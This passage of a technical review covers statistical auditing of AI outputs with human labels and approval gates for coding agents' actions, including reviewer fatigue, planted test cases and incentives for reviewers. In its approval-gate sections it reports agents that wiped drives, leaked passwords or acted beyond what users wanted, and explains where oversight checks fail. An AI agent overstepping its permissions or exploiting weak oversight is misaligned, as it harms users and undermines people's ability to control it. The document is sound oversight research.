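An output with an audit probability of zero would need an infinite weight, and a very small probability can make the estimate imprecise. If people label 91 doubtful outputs and only nine safe ones, the estimate is still right on average, but its standard error is 4.2 percentage points, nearly twice that of a simple random sample. In 83% of such samples, people would find no bad outputs among the nine safe ones, and the estimate would be near 4%. In the other samples, each bad output found among the nine would add ten percentage points to the estimate.

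Designers of adaptive testing methods set a minimum probability that each output is checked, or include some purely random checks. The minimum also helps because developers have less reason to fix outputs they can predict people will never check.

Random checks also keep the estimate unbiased when the judge gets worse, though the estimate becomes less precise. Suppose an update to the system makes its mistakes harder to spot, so that 6% of the outputs scored safe are now bad and the overall error rate is 9.4%. With the same 72 and 28 labels, the estimate is still right on average, but its standard error rises to 2.7 points. An adaptive test that relies on outdated curves doesn't have this protection against bias.

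Reviewers have to judge the outputs correctly, though. If they miss half of the bad outputs they see, the estimate will settle around 2.9% instead of 5.8%.

### Correcting the judge's average

Scores can also enter the calculation directly, much as predictions did in Zhang and colleagues' corrected random samples. The judge has scored all 1,000 outputs, so its average has almost no sampling error, but it may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, a name that dates from a 2023 paper in *Science*, estimates the bias from the human labels and removes it:

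estimate = average judge score over all outputs + average of (human label − judge score) over the labelled outputs

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) shows why this works. On average, the correction equals the judge's bias with the sign reversed, so adding it to the judge's estimate gives an estimate of the same quantity as an ordinary survey, however biased the predictions are. Mozer points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) that survey statisticians already knew this method as the difference estimator.

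In the example, suppose the judge scores every doubtful output 1 (bad) and every safe one 0 (good), so its average score is 10%. In a typical random sample of 100, people find that six of the ten doubtful outputs are fine and about two of the 90 safe ones are bad. The average correction is about −4.2 percentage points, which brings the estimated error rate to 5.8%.

The correction removes the bias, but its standard error is 2.8 points, worse than the 2.3 from ignoring the judge. The judge is wrong on 78 outputs in 1,000, and each error adds noise to the correction. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025), this kind of correction in general isn't worth using if the judge's mean squared error is larger than the variance of the human labels. Here the mean squared error is 0.078 and the variance is 0.055.

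A later version, PPI++, fixes this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight that the analyst estimates from the labels. The best weight in the example is 0.38, the gap between the two groups' failure rates. In effect, each doubtful output counts as 0.38 of a failure instead of a whole one. The standard error falls to 2.0 points, the same as proportional strata achieved without any correction.

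The results match because both methods remove the same error, which comes from having too many or too few doubtful outputs in the sample. Once the organisation has stratified by the judge's two scores, the correction adds nothing. Real judges give finer scores, so some useful differences may remain within each stratum, and experiments are needed to measure how much they help.

### Audit probabilities for individual outputs

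Active inference, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, combines the correction with unequal audit probabilities. Each output contributes the judge's score, and an output that a person has checked also contributes

(human label − judge score) / audit probability

The estimate is the average of these contributions over all outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability of auditing an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output, up to a maximum of 1. People then check more often where the judge is more likely to be wrong. If the judge is about equally unreliable everywhere, people check all outputs at the same rate.

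Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out what that rate should be when scoring costs money too. It is

√[(cost of a score / cost of a label) × judge's squared error / (variance of labels − judge's squared error)]

If a judge's score costs 1/400 as much as a human label and the judge's squared error is half the variance of the labels, people should check 5% of the scored outputs. A more accurate judge or cheaper scores would lower that share.

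Nobody knows in advance where the judge will be wrong, so a program has to predict its errors from earlier ones, which is the method's weak point. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, tested how much these predictions help. They reran Zrnic and Candès's published code on a survey taken after an American election. The original method bases half of each audit probability on predicted error and keeps the other half the same for everyone. Giving everyone the same probability instead produced slightly narrower intervals. On two other real datasets and one artificial one, equal probabilities did about as well as the mixture and often better.

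### What correction adds to a stratified sample

Many studies compare a new method with a simple random sample, which doesn't use the judge. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, asked the harder question of what each refinement adds for a team that has already stratified by score.

The team tested the methods on four datasets that people had labelled in full. Three record which of two answers people preferred: AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors vote between models' answers) and HelpSteer3. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems and records whether the cited evidence supports each answer. The team hid the labels, revealed only those that a method selected, up to a quarter of the total, and compared the method's estimate with the true average.

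Sorting the outputs into ten strata by score and sampling each stratum in proportion to its size reduced squared error by 7 to 38% on the preference data and by 66% for one question-answering system, compared with sampling that ignored the scores. The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the outputs, so it came from the information in the scores.

Also correcting the estimate reduced squared error by only another 1.00 to 5.27%. These figures are upper limits because they assume the analyst knows the best weight for the judge in every stratum. When the team estimated the weights from the available labels, the correction made the preference estimates very slightly worse. On AttributedQA, it improved the estimates for some systems, by about 3% at most.

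Without score strata, one standard correction reduced squared error on the preference data by 5 to 38%, almost exactly the range that stratification achieved. A team can therefore get most of the benefit from either method alone. Stratification is easier to explain and needs no fitted weights, but the team has to plan it before labelling starts, whereas it can apply correction to a random sample that people have already labelled.

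Using more strata can make the estimate less accurate. With 100 labels and ten strata for each of HelpSteer3's four task types, 30 of the 40 strata got only two labels each. Five strata per type gave a smaller error. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten strata, or fewer when few labels are available.

### When a confident judge sends the labels to the wrong place

Neyman's rule had a larger expected gain in the worked example, but it requires knowing how much the human labels vary within each stratum. Before any labelling, that variation can only be estimated from the judge's own confidence. Liu and colleagues used this confidence to set the allocation on AttributedQA. Compared with proportional sampling, squared error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, and rose for the other six, by up to 71.7%.

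For the system with the largest gain, the five lowest-scoring strata contained no variation, because people gave every answer in a stratum the same label. Moving labels away from those strata therefore didn't make the estimate less precise. For the system with the largest loss, the judge was overconfident about the top stratum. It scored those answers as almost certainly supported by the evidence, but people agreed for only 77% of them, and the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five.

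The same problem can arise in the worked example if the judge's scores imply that only 0.1% of the "safe" outputs are bad when the true figure is 2%. Neyman's rule then assigns those outputs 37 labels instead of 72, and the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, worse than the 2.0 from proportional sampling.

An easy precaution is to soften the judge's probabilities so that it is treated as less confident, for example by changing 80% to 67%. When Liu and colleagues tried this, it reduced the error in 20 of 27 comparisons, while sharpening the probabilities increased it in 26. Softening moves the allocation closer to proportional sampling, which limits both the gains and the losses.

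A team could also use some labels for a pilot to find out where people's verdicts vary. Liu and colleagues used at least a fifth of their labels this way and allocated the rest based on the results. On AttributedQA, this did worse for all 19 systems than allocating by the judge's confidence, since a small pilot estimates variation poorly. Averaging the two allocations did better than using the judge's confidence alone for 17 of the 19 systems, typically reducing squared error by about 7%. But the same average helped in only one of eight comparisons on the preference data.

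The team also tested RobustASI, a refined form of active inference that runs a pilot and then sets an audit probability for each output. It beat the same procedure with equal audit probabilities for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat a plain stratified sample for only four. Someone who saw only the first comparison would conclude that active selection nearly always works.

### Intervals that are too narrow

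An organisation that has promised to keep failures below some limit needs a reliable interval as well as a good estimate. Adaptive allocation can make the interval less reliable even when it improves the estimate. When Liu and colleagues averaged the pilot's allocation with the judge's, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.1 to 93.5% of the time, depending on the system. When they followed the pilot alone, the intervals contained it 75.2 to 91.2% of the time.

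One cause is that the same labels are used both to allocate further labels and to estimate the error rate. If the pilot finds no failures in a stratum, the program estimates that the stratum varies little and assigns it few further labels, so a lucky result keeps a large influence on the estimate. The other cause is that a few labels measure variation unreliably, which can also be a problem in a fixed sample. With Neyman's split in the worked example, there is a 23% chance that none of the 72 safe outputs in the sample is bad. The estimate would then typically be about 4%, and the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, roughly half the true figure. Yet 72 checks with no failures only rule out a failure rate above about 4% among the safe outputs.

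Allocating labels by the judge's confidence can improve the estimates for individual systems but make the choice between them less reliable. With 250 labels per system, this method improved the estimates for most of the 19 systems, but it identified the best one in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels, it picked the wrong system 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling.

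Liu and colleagues recommend that a team with no relevant past human labels start with proportional sampling within score strata. Their results support this well. A team with many past labels can replay them to see whether Neyman's rule or a correction would have helped and, if so, use it for similar outputs.

### Stopping when the answer is precise enough

The methods described so far fix the number of labels in advance. An organisation might prefer to check the interval as labels arrive and stop when it is narrow enough. With ordinary confidence intervals, this raises the risk of a wrong conclusion, as it does in a licensing exam.

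*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose confidence intervals remain valid whenever people stop checking. Outputs arrive one at a time, and several automatic judges score each of them. At first, every output has the same probability of being sent to a person. Once the program has at least 30 human labels, it predicts the standard deviation of the human label for outputs with given scores, and sets the probability of a check in proportion to that prediction. This is Neyman's rule applied to single outputs, with a minimum probability so that any output could be checked.

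The intervals are based on a betting argument. Suppose a gambler bets repeatedly against the claim that the failure rate is 6%, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, however long the betting goes on. The program keeps a running bet of this kind against every possible rate and drops a rate once the bet against it has grown twentyfold. The remaining rates form the interval. Because the 5% limit covers the whole sequence of bets, people can check the interval after every label without raising the chance that it ever excludes the true rate above 5%.

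Gao and colleagues tried this on 10,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often a strong language model's preferences match people's, which was about 62% of the time. To reach an interval ten percentage points wide, their method needed about 870 human labels, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method. It needed 483 labels instead of 566 on a set of news articles rated for political leaning, and 616 instead of 742 on a set of headlines labelled for misinformation. Throughout, the intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, as intended.

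These savings call for caution because the best competing method in all three cases was a version of RobustASI, a method that did worse than a plain stratified sample on most of Liu and colleagues' systems. Gao and colleagues also didn't include a stratified sample, so it isn't clear how their method would compare with one.

Being able to stop at any time also requires more labels. If an organisation fixes its sample size in advance and ignores the judges, an ordinary 95% interval for a rate of 62% is ten points wide after 362 random labels, less than half of the 870 needed when it can stop at any time. An organisation that can plan its sample should probably do so, and keep the flexible method for continuous monitoring, where someone will be looking at the figures every day anyway.

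In an experiment with artificial data, Gao and colleagues kept the audit probabilities equal and changed only the calculation. Their method needed 36% fewer labels than standard prediction-powered inference at one target confidence interval width. Choosing outputs by how much people's verdicts were predicted to vary then reduced the number of labels by about another 10% at a slightly narrower width. Choosing outputs on which the judges were unsure did no better than equal probabilities, and choosing those on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse. Both are common rules for deciding what a person should review, but they fail here because the choice should depend on how much people's verdicts vary, which the judges' doubts may not reflect.

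Gao and colleagues assume that the mix of outputs stays the same over time and that human labels contain no errors. A company that updates its AI system every month breaks the first assumption, so it would have to restart the estimate after each update or accept an error rate averaged over several versions.

An organisation that only needs to know whether the failure rate is acceptable can stop checking even sooner. Ham and colleagues extend Wald's test with a program that also decides whether to ask the judge, a person, or the judge and then a person. In simulations, this cost up to 36% less than using only people or only the judge, whichever was cheaper, and up to 39% less when the test had to be stricter. The savings were largest when human labels were neither very cheap nor very expensive. Using the method requires knowing how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, so a new user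 has to pay for a pilot in which people and the judge score the same outputs.

### Sharing labels among many tasks

A company may use AI for dozens of tasks and have one pool of reviewers for all of them. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao apply Neyman's rule to whole tasks. They correct each task's estimate with PPI++ and call the variance that remains after the correction the task's difficulty. The best number of labels for a task is proportional to

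√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

A task four times as difficult as another should therefore get twice as many labels.

Their program estimates each task's difficulty as labels come in. It first gives every task three labels, then repeatedly sends the next label to the task where it should reduce the total error most. To avoid neglecting a task that only looks easy, it adds a bonus to the task's estimated difficulty. The bonus shrinks as the task collects labels.

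In simulations with 100 tasks, this method matched the accuracy of dividing labels equally among tasks, with up to 22.7% fewer labels. The team then tested it on real survey data, treating each of 68 multiple-choice questions as a task. A language model had predicted each respondent's answers. In this test, the method needed at most 4.5% fewer labels.

Most of the difference arises because there was more to gain in the simulation than on the survey. If tasks are equally important and cost the same, the extra error from equal shares depends only on how much the square roots of the difficulties vary. Equal shares gave 36.4% more expected error than the ideal allocation in the simulation with 2,000 labels, and about 10% more on the survey. Because error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, knowing every difficulty in advance would have saved only about 27% of the labels in the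 simulation and 9% on the survey. The learning program achieved most of that saving in the simulation and about half of it on the survey.

The survey questions were more alike partly because the language model's predictions were of limited use. For 21 of the 68 questions it gave every respondent the same answer, and for five others its predictions went in the opposite direction from people's answers, so the program ignored them. People's answers also varied over time, and no allocation rule or better model can remove that noise. Respondents who had answered the same questions in an earlier wave gave matching answers 82% of the time on the study's measure, and the model's answers matched theirs 76% of the time.

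Unlucky early labels explain some of the rest. Twenty-five of the questions had only two possible answers. If 20% of people would say yes to such a question, there is a 51% chance that the first three all say no. Everyone then seems to agree, and the program assigns the question few more labels even though the estimate is still wrong. The same problem narrowed the intervals in Liu and colleagues' pilots. Because of it, splitting labels equally among the questions gave more accurate results on the survey until the budget reached about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question.

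The case for dividing reviewers' time unequally is stronger when some errors matter more than others. When Ye, Lyu and Tao gave the survey questions different weights to reflect this, their program's error was 3 to 15% lower than with equal shares. When importance, cost and difficulty all varied, it was up to 40% lower. A company usually knows that a mistake in a supplier payment costs more than one in a meeting summary, and can use that knowledge to divide its reviewers' time before anyone labels any outputs.

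## Approving an AI agent's actions when the reviewer tires

The difference between a serious mistake and a minor one matters even more at an approval gate, where a person allows or blocks an AI agent's proposed actions. The reviewer should see the actions where their decision is most likely to prevent a large loss, but not so many that they stop reading the requests.

### The value of asking

Suppose an agent wants to rename a file and update a customer database. Either action could turn out to be a mistake:

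| Action | Chance of a mistake | Loss from a mistake | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | 50% | $1 | 1 bit | $0.50 |
| Update the database | 1% | $1,000 | 0.08 bits | $10 |

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Choosing the action with the most uncertain outcome would mean asking the reviewer about the file, even though the database update has 20 times the expected loss.

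The value of information is a better guide here than Fisher information. It is the improvement that an answer is expected to make to a decision, minus the cost of getting the answer. For an action that would otherwise go ahead, this is

value = p × h × L − (1 − p) × f × B − c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and B is the benefit if it isn't. The reviewer blocks a harmful action with probability h and a harmless one with probability f, and c is the cost of the request. If the reviewer never makes a mistake and a request costs $1 of their time, asking about the update is worth $9 and asking about the file loses 50 cents. But if the reviewer catches only 10% of harmful updates, asking about the update breaks even.

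The value of asking a person also depends on what the program does by default. If the update would bring the company only $2 and the expected loss from it is $10, the program should block it by default. Asking a person could then gain the company at most about $2, if the update is harmless and the person approves it.

Estimating p is hard, because it takes about 300 checks with no failures to show that a failure rate is below 1%. The possible loss is usually easier to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that sorts actions roughly this way. Reading files needs no approval, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can review those edits with version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to an automatic check.

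The same reasoning can narrow what to ask about a single case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and has a language model score all ten. A person then judges the aspects where human opinion would still be uncertain given the model's score and would change the overall verdict. With three human judgments per paper, this rule predicted reviewers' overall scores almost as well as with all ten. Choosing the aspects where the model and people disagreed most did much worse, because a model that always scores too high by the same amount is easy to correct. A program extracted the human judgments from published reviews, which probably makes the results look better than they should. An approval gate could apply the method by asking "Did you mean to change the live database?" instead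 of showing the reviewer a whole script.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

The cost of a request should include its effect on the requests that follow. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the June 2026 paper that compared two guards for a coding agent, estimates this effect in a simulation. The author labelled 125 agent actions: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk, and the guard sent every action above some threshold to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

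r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer is perfect for the first C requests, then gets two percentage points worse with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. "Dangerous" here covers the actions that needed approval as well as those to block:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through | Dangerous actions that got through if the guard sent everything |
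|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer never tired, sending them every action would have let no dangerous ones through. The shares of actions that were safest to send for review aren't a guide for real systems, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than a working developer would see. The labels are also debatable, because three language models playing different kinds of reviewer agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

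The paper says plainly that its result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. A small example shows how much the curve matters. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, of which ten are harmful, and the 50 that the guard scores as riskiest include eight of those ten. The reviewer has a capacity of 50 and then declines at the same rate as in the paper, but to different minimums. If the actions arrive in random order, the reviewer and guard together miss this many of the ten:

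| Reviewer | Guard sends the 50 riskiest | Guard sends all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Never tires | 2 | 0 |
| Declines to 80% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Declines to 20% | 2 | 5.2 |

Sending everything is therefore worse only if fatigue greatly reduces the reviewer's accuracy and the guard is good at ranking actions. If the 50 actions were chosen at random, they would include only two or three of the harmful ones, and sending everything would be better even with the most tired reviewer.

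*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) assumes a different curve, in which simulated people improve during a short warm-up and then decline in an S-shape. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. If real reviewers behave like this, an important request shouldn't be the first one they see that day.

### What happens to real reviewers

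Reviewers' performance doesn't always decline during real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Their cancer detection rate didn't fall over 200 consecutive cases. They also became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. However, these experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks, whereas a developer gets permission requests in the middle of other work.

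Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one permission request that had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% fits the idea of limited capacity, but the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, whereas the simulated reviewer catches everything when fresh. Sending fewer requests might prevent the decline, but it wouldn't make these reviewers reliable. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The company also published the figures to explain why it was making automatic approval the default.

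The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. The check does worse on some real cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

### Why people approve everything

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests and simply accept them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found it in a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Some agents had wiped whole drives or leaked passwords. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to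 decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. The paper concludes that excessive and uninformative requests drive users to always allow. Public reports can't show how often this happens, since nobody reports harm that a careful user prevented.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much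 people used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents.

A program that learns from past approvals could make this worse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A tired user might approve ten deletions without reading them, and the program might then stop asking about deletions even though the user never decided to allow them all.

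Rules that users write in advance aren't an easy solution either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared these rules with automatic review and with approval of each action in a simulated day of agent work. Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 participants, the users' own rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than either alternative. Participants had explicitly approved most of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

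### Fewer requests and easier undoing

When people can undo an action, it can do less harm, so asking them to approve it first is less useful. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive steps, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, users had to make fewer decisions and the agents succeeded as often as before.

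Users may also pay more attention to requests that describe a whole piece of work. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This shows that users still read plans, but it doesn't prove that they would spot danger more often, since they may reject many plans because they prefer another approach.

An organisation can also limit how many requests each reviewer gets and prioritise those with the highest value. It should keep a few places for randomly chosen actions that the guard scored as safe, since the guard's scores may be wrong. Once a reviewer reaches the limit, letting the remaining actions run would remove the protection on the busiest days, so it is safer to hold them for later or run them only where someone can undo the results.

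The limit on requests has to cover all the agents that share a reviewer, because ten agents that each send a reasonable 20 requests a day send 200 in total. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents.

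### Testing the reviewer

An organisation can find the right limit by testing the reviewer. It mixes in planted cases, made-up requests with known answers, and records how often the reviewer gets them right. Item response theory applies again here, because a reviewer answers many requests and stays roughly the same person. The program can also choose planted cases that suit the reviewer's level. A planted command must never run, whatever the reviewer answers.

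Exam boards have a model for differences between human markers, called many-facet Rasch measurement, which John Linacre developed in the 1980s. It adds the marker's severity, s, to the Rasch formula. For a reviewer who approves or rejects an agent's work, it gives

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b − s)))

where θ is the agent's ability and b is the difficulty of the task. If θ − b is 1, a lenient reviewer with s = −1 approves 88% of the work and a severe one with s = 1 approves 50%. Without the severity term, an agent that always had the severe reviewer would look much worse than an equally good agent that had the lenient one. The model can separate the agents' quality from the reviewers' severity only if the reviewers judge some of the same cases or agents, and planted cases can provide this overlap.

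How strict a reviewer is doesn't show how well they can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, since someone who blocks everything will catch every harmful action. Suppose one reviewer blocks 80% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones, while a stricter reviewer blocks 95% and 50%. Their scores on d′, the usual measure of this skill, are about equal, at roughly 1.7 and 1.6. Calculating d′ requires both rates, so the planted cases have to include harmless actions too.

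It takes many planted cases to measure how often one reviewer catches harmful requests. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 could have a true catch rate of about 58 to 92%. If one request in 50 is a harmful planted case and the reviewer handles 50 requests a day, collecting those 20 results takes four working weeks. An organisation can therefore use planted cases to identify a reviewer who misses most problems, but not to tell whether someone is missing more than usual on a particular afternoon. To find out how many requests people can handle before their accuracy drops, it would have to combine results from many reviewers.

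A simple attention check at the start isn't enough. In a public image-labelling dataset examined in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), nine people passed the attention checks but became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions. The paper also presents a program that uses a person's recent record to decide whether that person or the AI should handle the next case. With simulated experts, it did better than standard methods that ignore changes over time. But it needs prompt feedback on whether the person was right, and at an approval gate, planted cases may be the only ones that provide it.

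Planted cases can also make reviewers more alert. People miss more targets when targets are rare (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*), and planted cases make them less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of real targets that the students found from 68% to 76%. But in another experiment, every planted target was the same letter, and the students got no better at finding the other letter.

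An organisation that plants only file deletions may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting deletions but not data leaks. Their results on planted deletions would then overstate how well they protect the whole system. A related problem is that planted tests can look unrealistic. Many countries require airports to project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, partly to identify weak screeners, but *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that some of the images look fake.

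### Paying reviewers to stay careful

A reviewer who is paid for correct answers has little reason to work hard when the AI is nearly always right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models this problem with a person who checks an AI's answers and chooses how much effort to make. In the simplest version, effort e catches a share e of the AI's mistakes and reduces the reviewer's payoff by e²/2.

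Suppose the organisation pays R for each correct final answer and the AI is wrong with probability p. Extra effort pays off only when the AI is wrong, so the reviewer's best choice is e = pR. To get the reviewer to catch 80% of mistakes, the organisation has to pay the following:

| Chance that the AI is wrong | Pay per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 800 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 0.32 per case. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to maintain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

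Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for correcting planted cases, in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong. If a share ρ of cases are planted and the reviewer earns a bonus b for correcting each one, the reviewer's best effort is e = ρb, however rarely the AI makes real mistakes. With 5% planted cases and a bonus of 16, the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.64 per case. This works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted cases without checking the answer, so Yin and colleagues suggest using real mistakes that the AI made in the past.

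In their simulations, which combined this bonus with a better choice of cases, the method matched the precision of other methods for about 70 to 80% less money. The simulated reviewers were perfectly rational and knew exactly how effort affected their results, so real savings could be much smaller.

An organisation would have to change the bonus before using it at an approval gate, because a reviewer there could collect every bonus by blocking everything. Yin and colleagues' reviewers can't do this because they have to supply the right answer. With the same 5% of planted cases and bonus of 16, the organisation would have to deduct at least 0.84 for each harmless action blocked to make blocking everything unprofitable. A larger deduction would discourage reviewers from blocking actions they have doubts about.

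Bonuses also suit people employed as reviewers better than developers who approve their own agents' actions. These developers aren't paid to read requests and mostly want to finish their work, so sending them fewer requests and making actions easier to undo will probably help them more.
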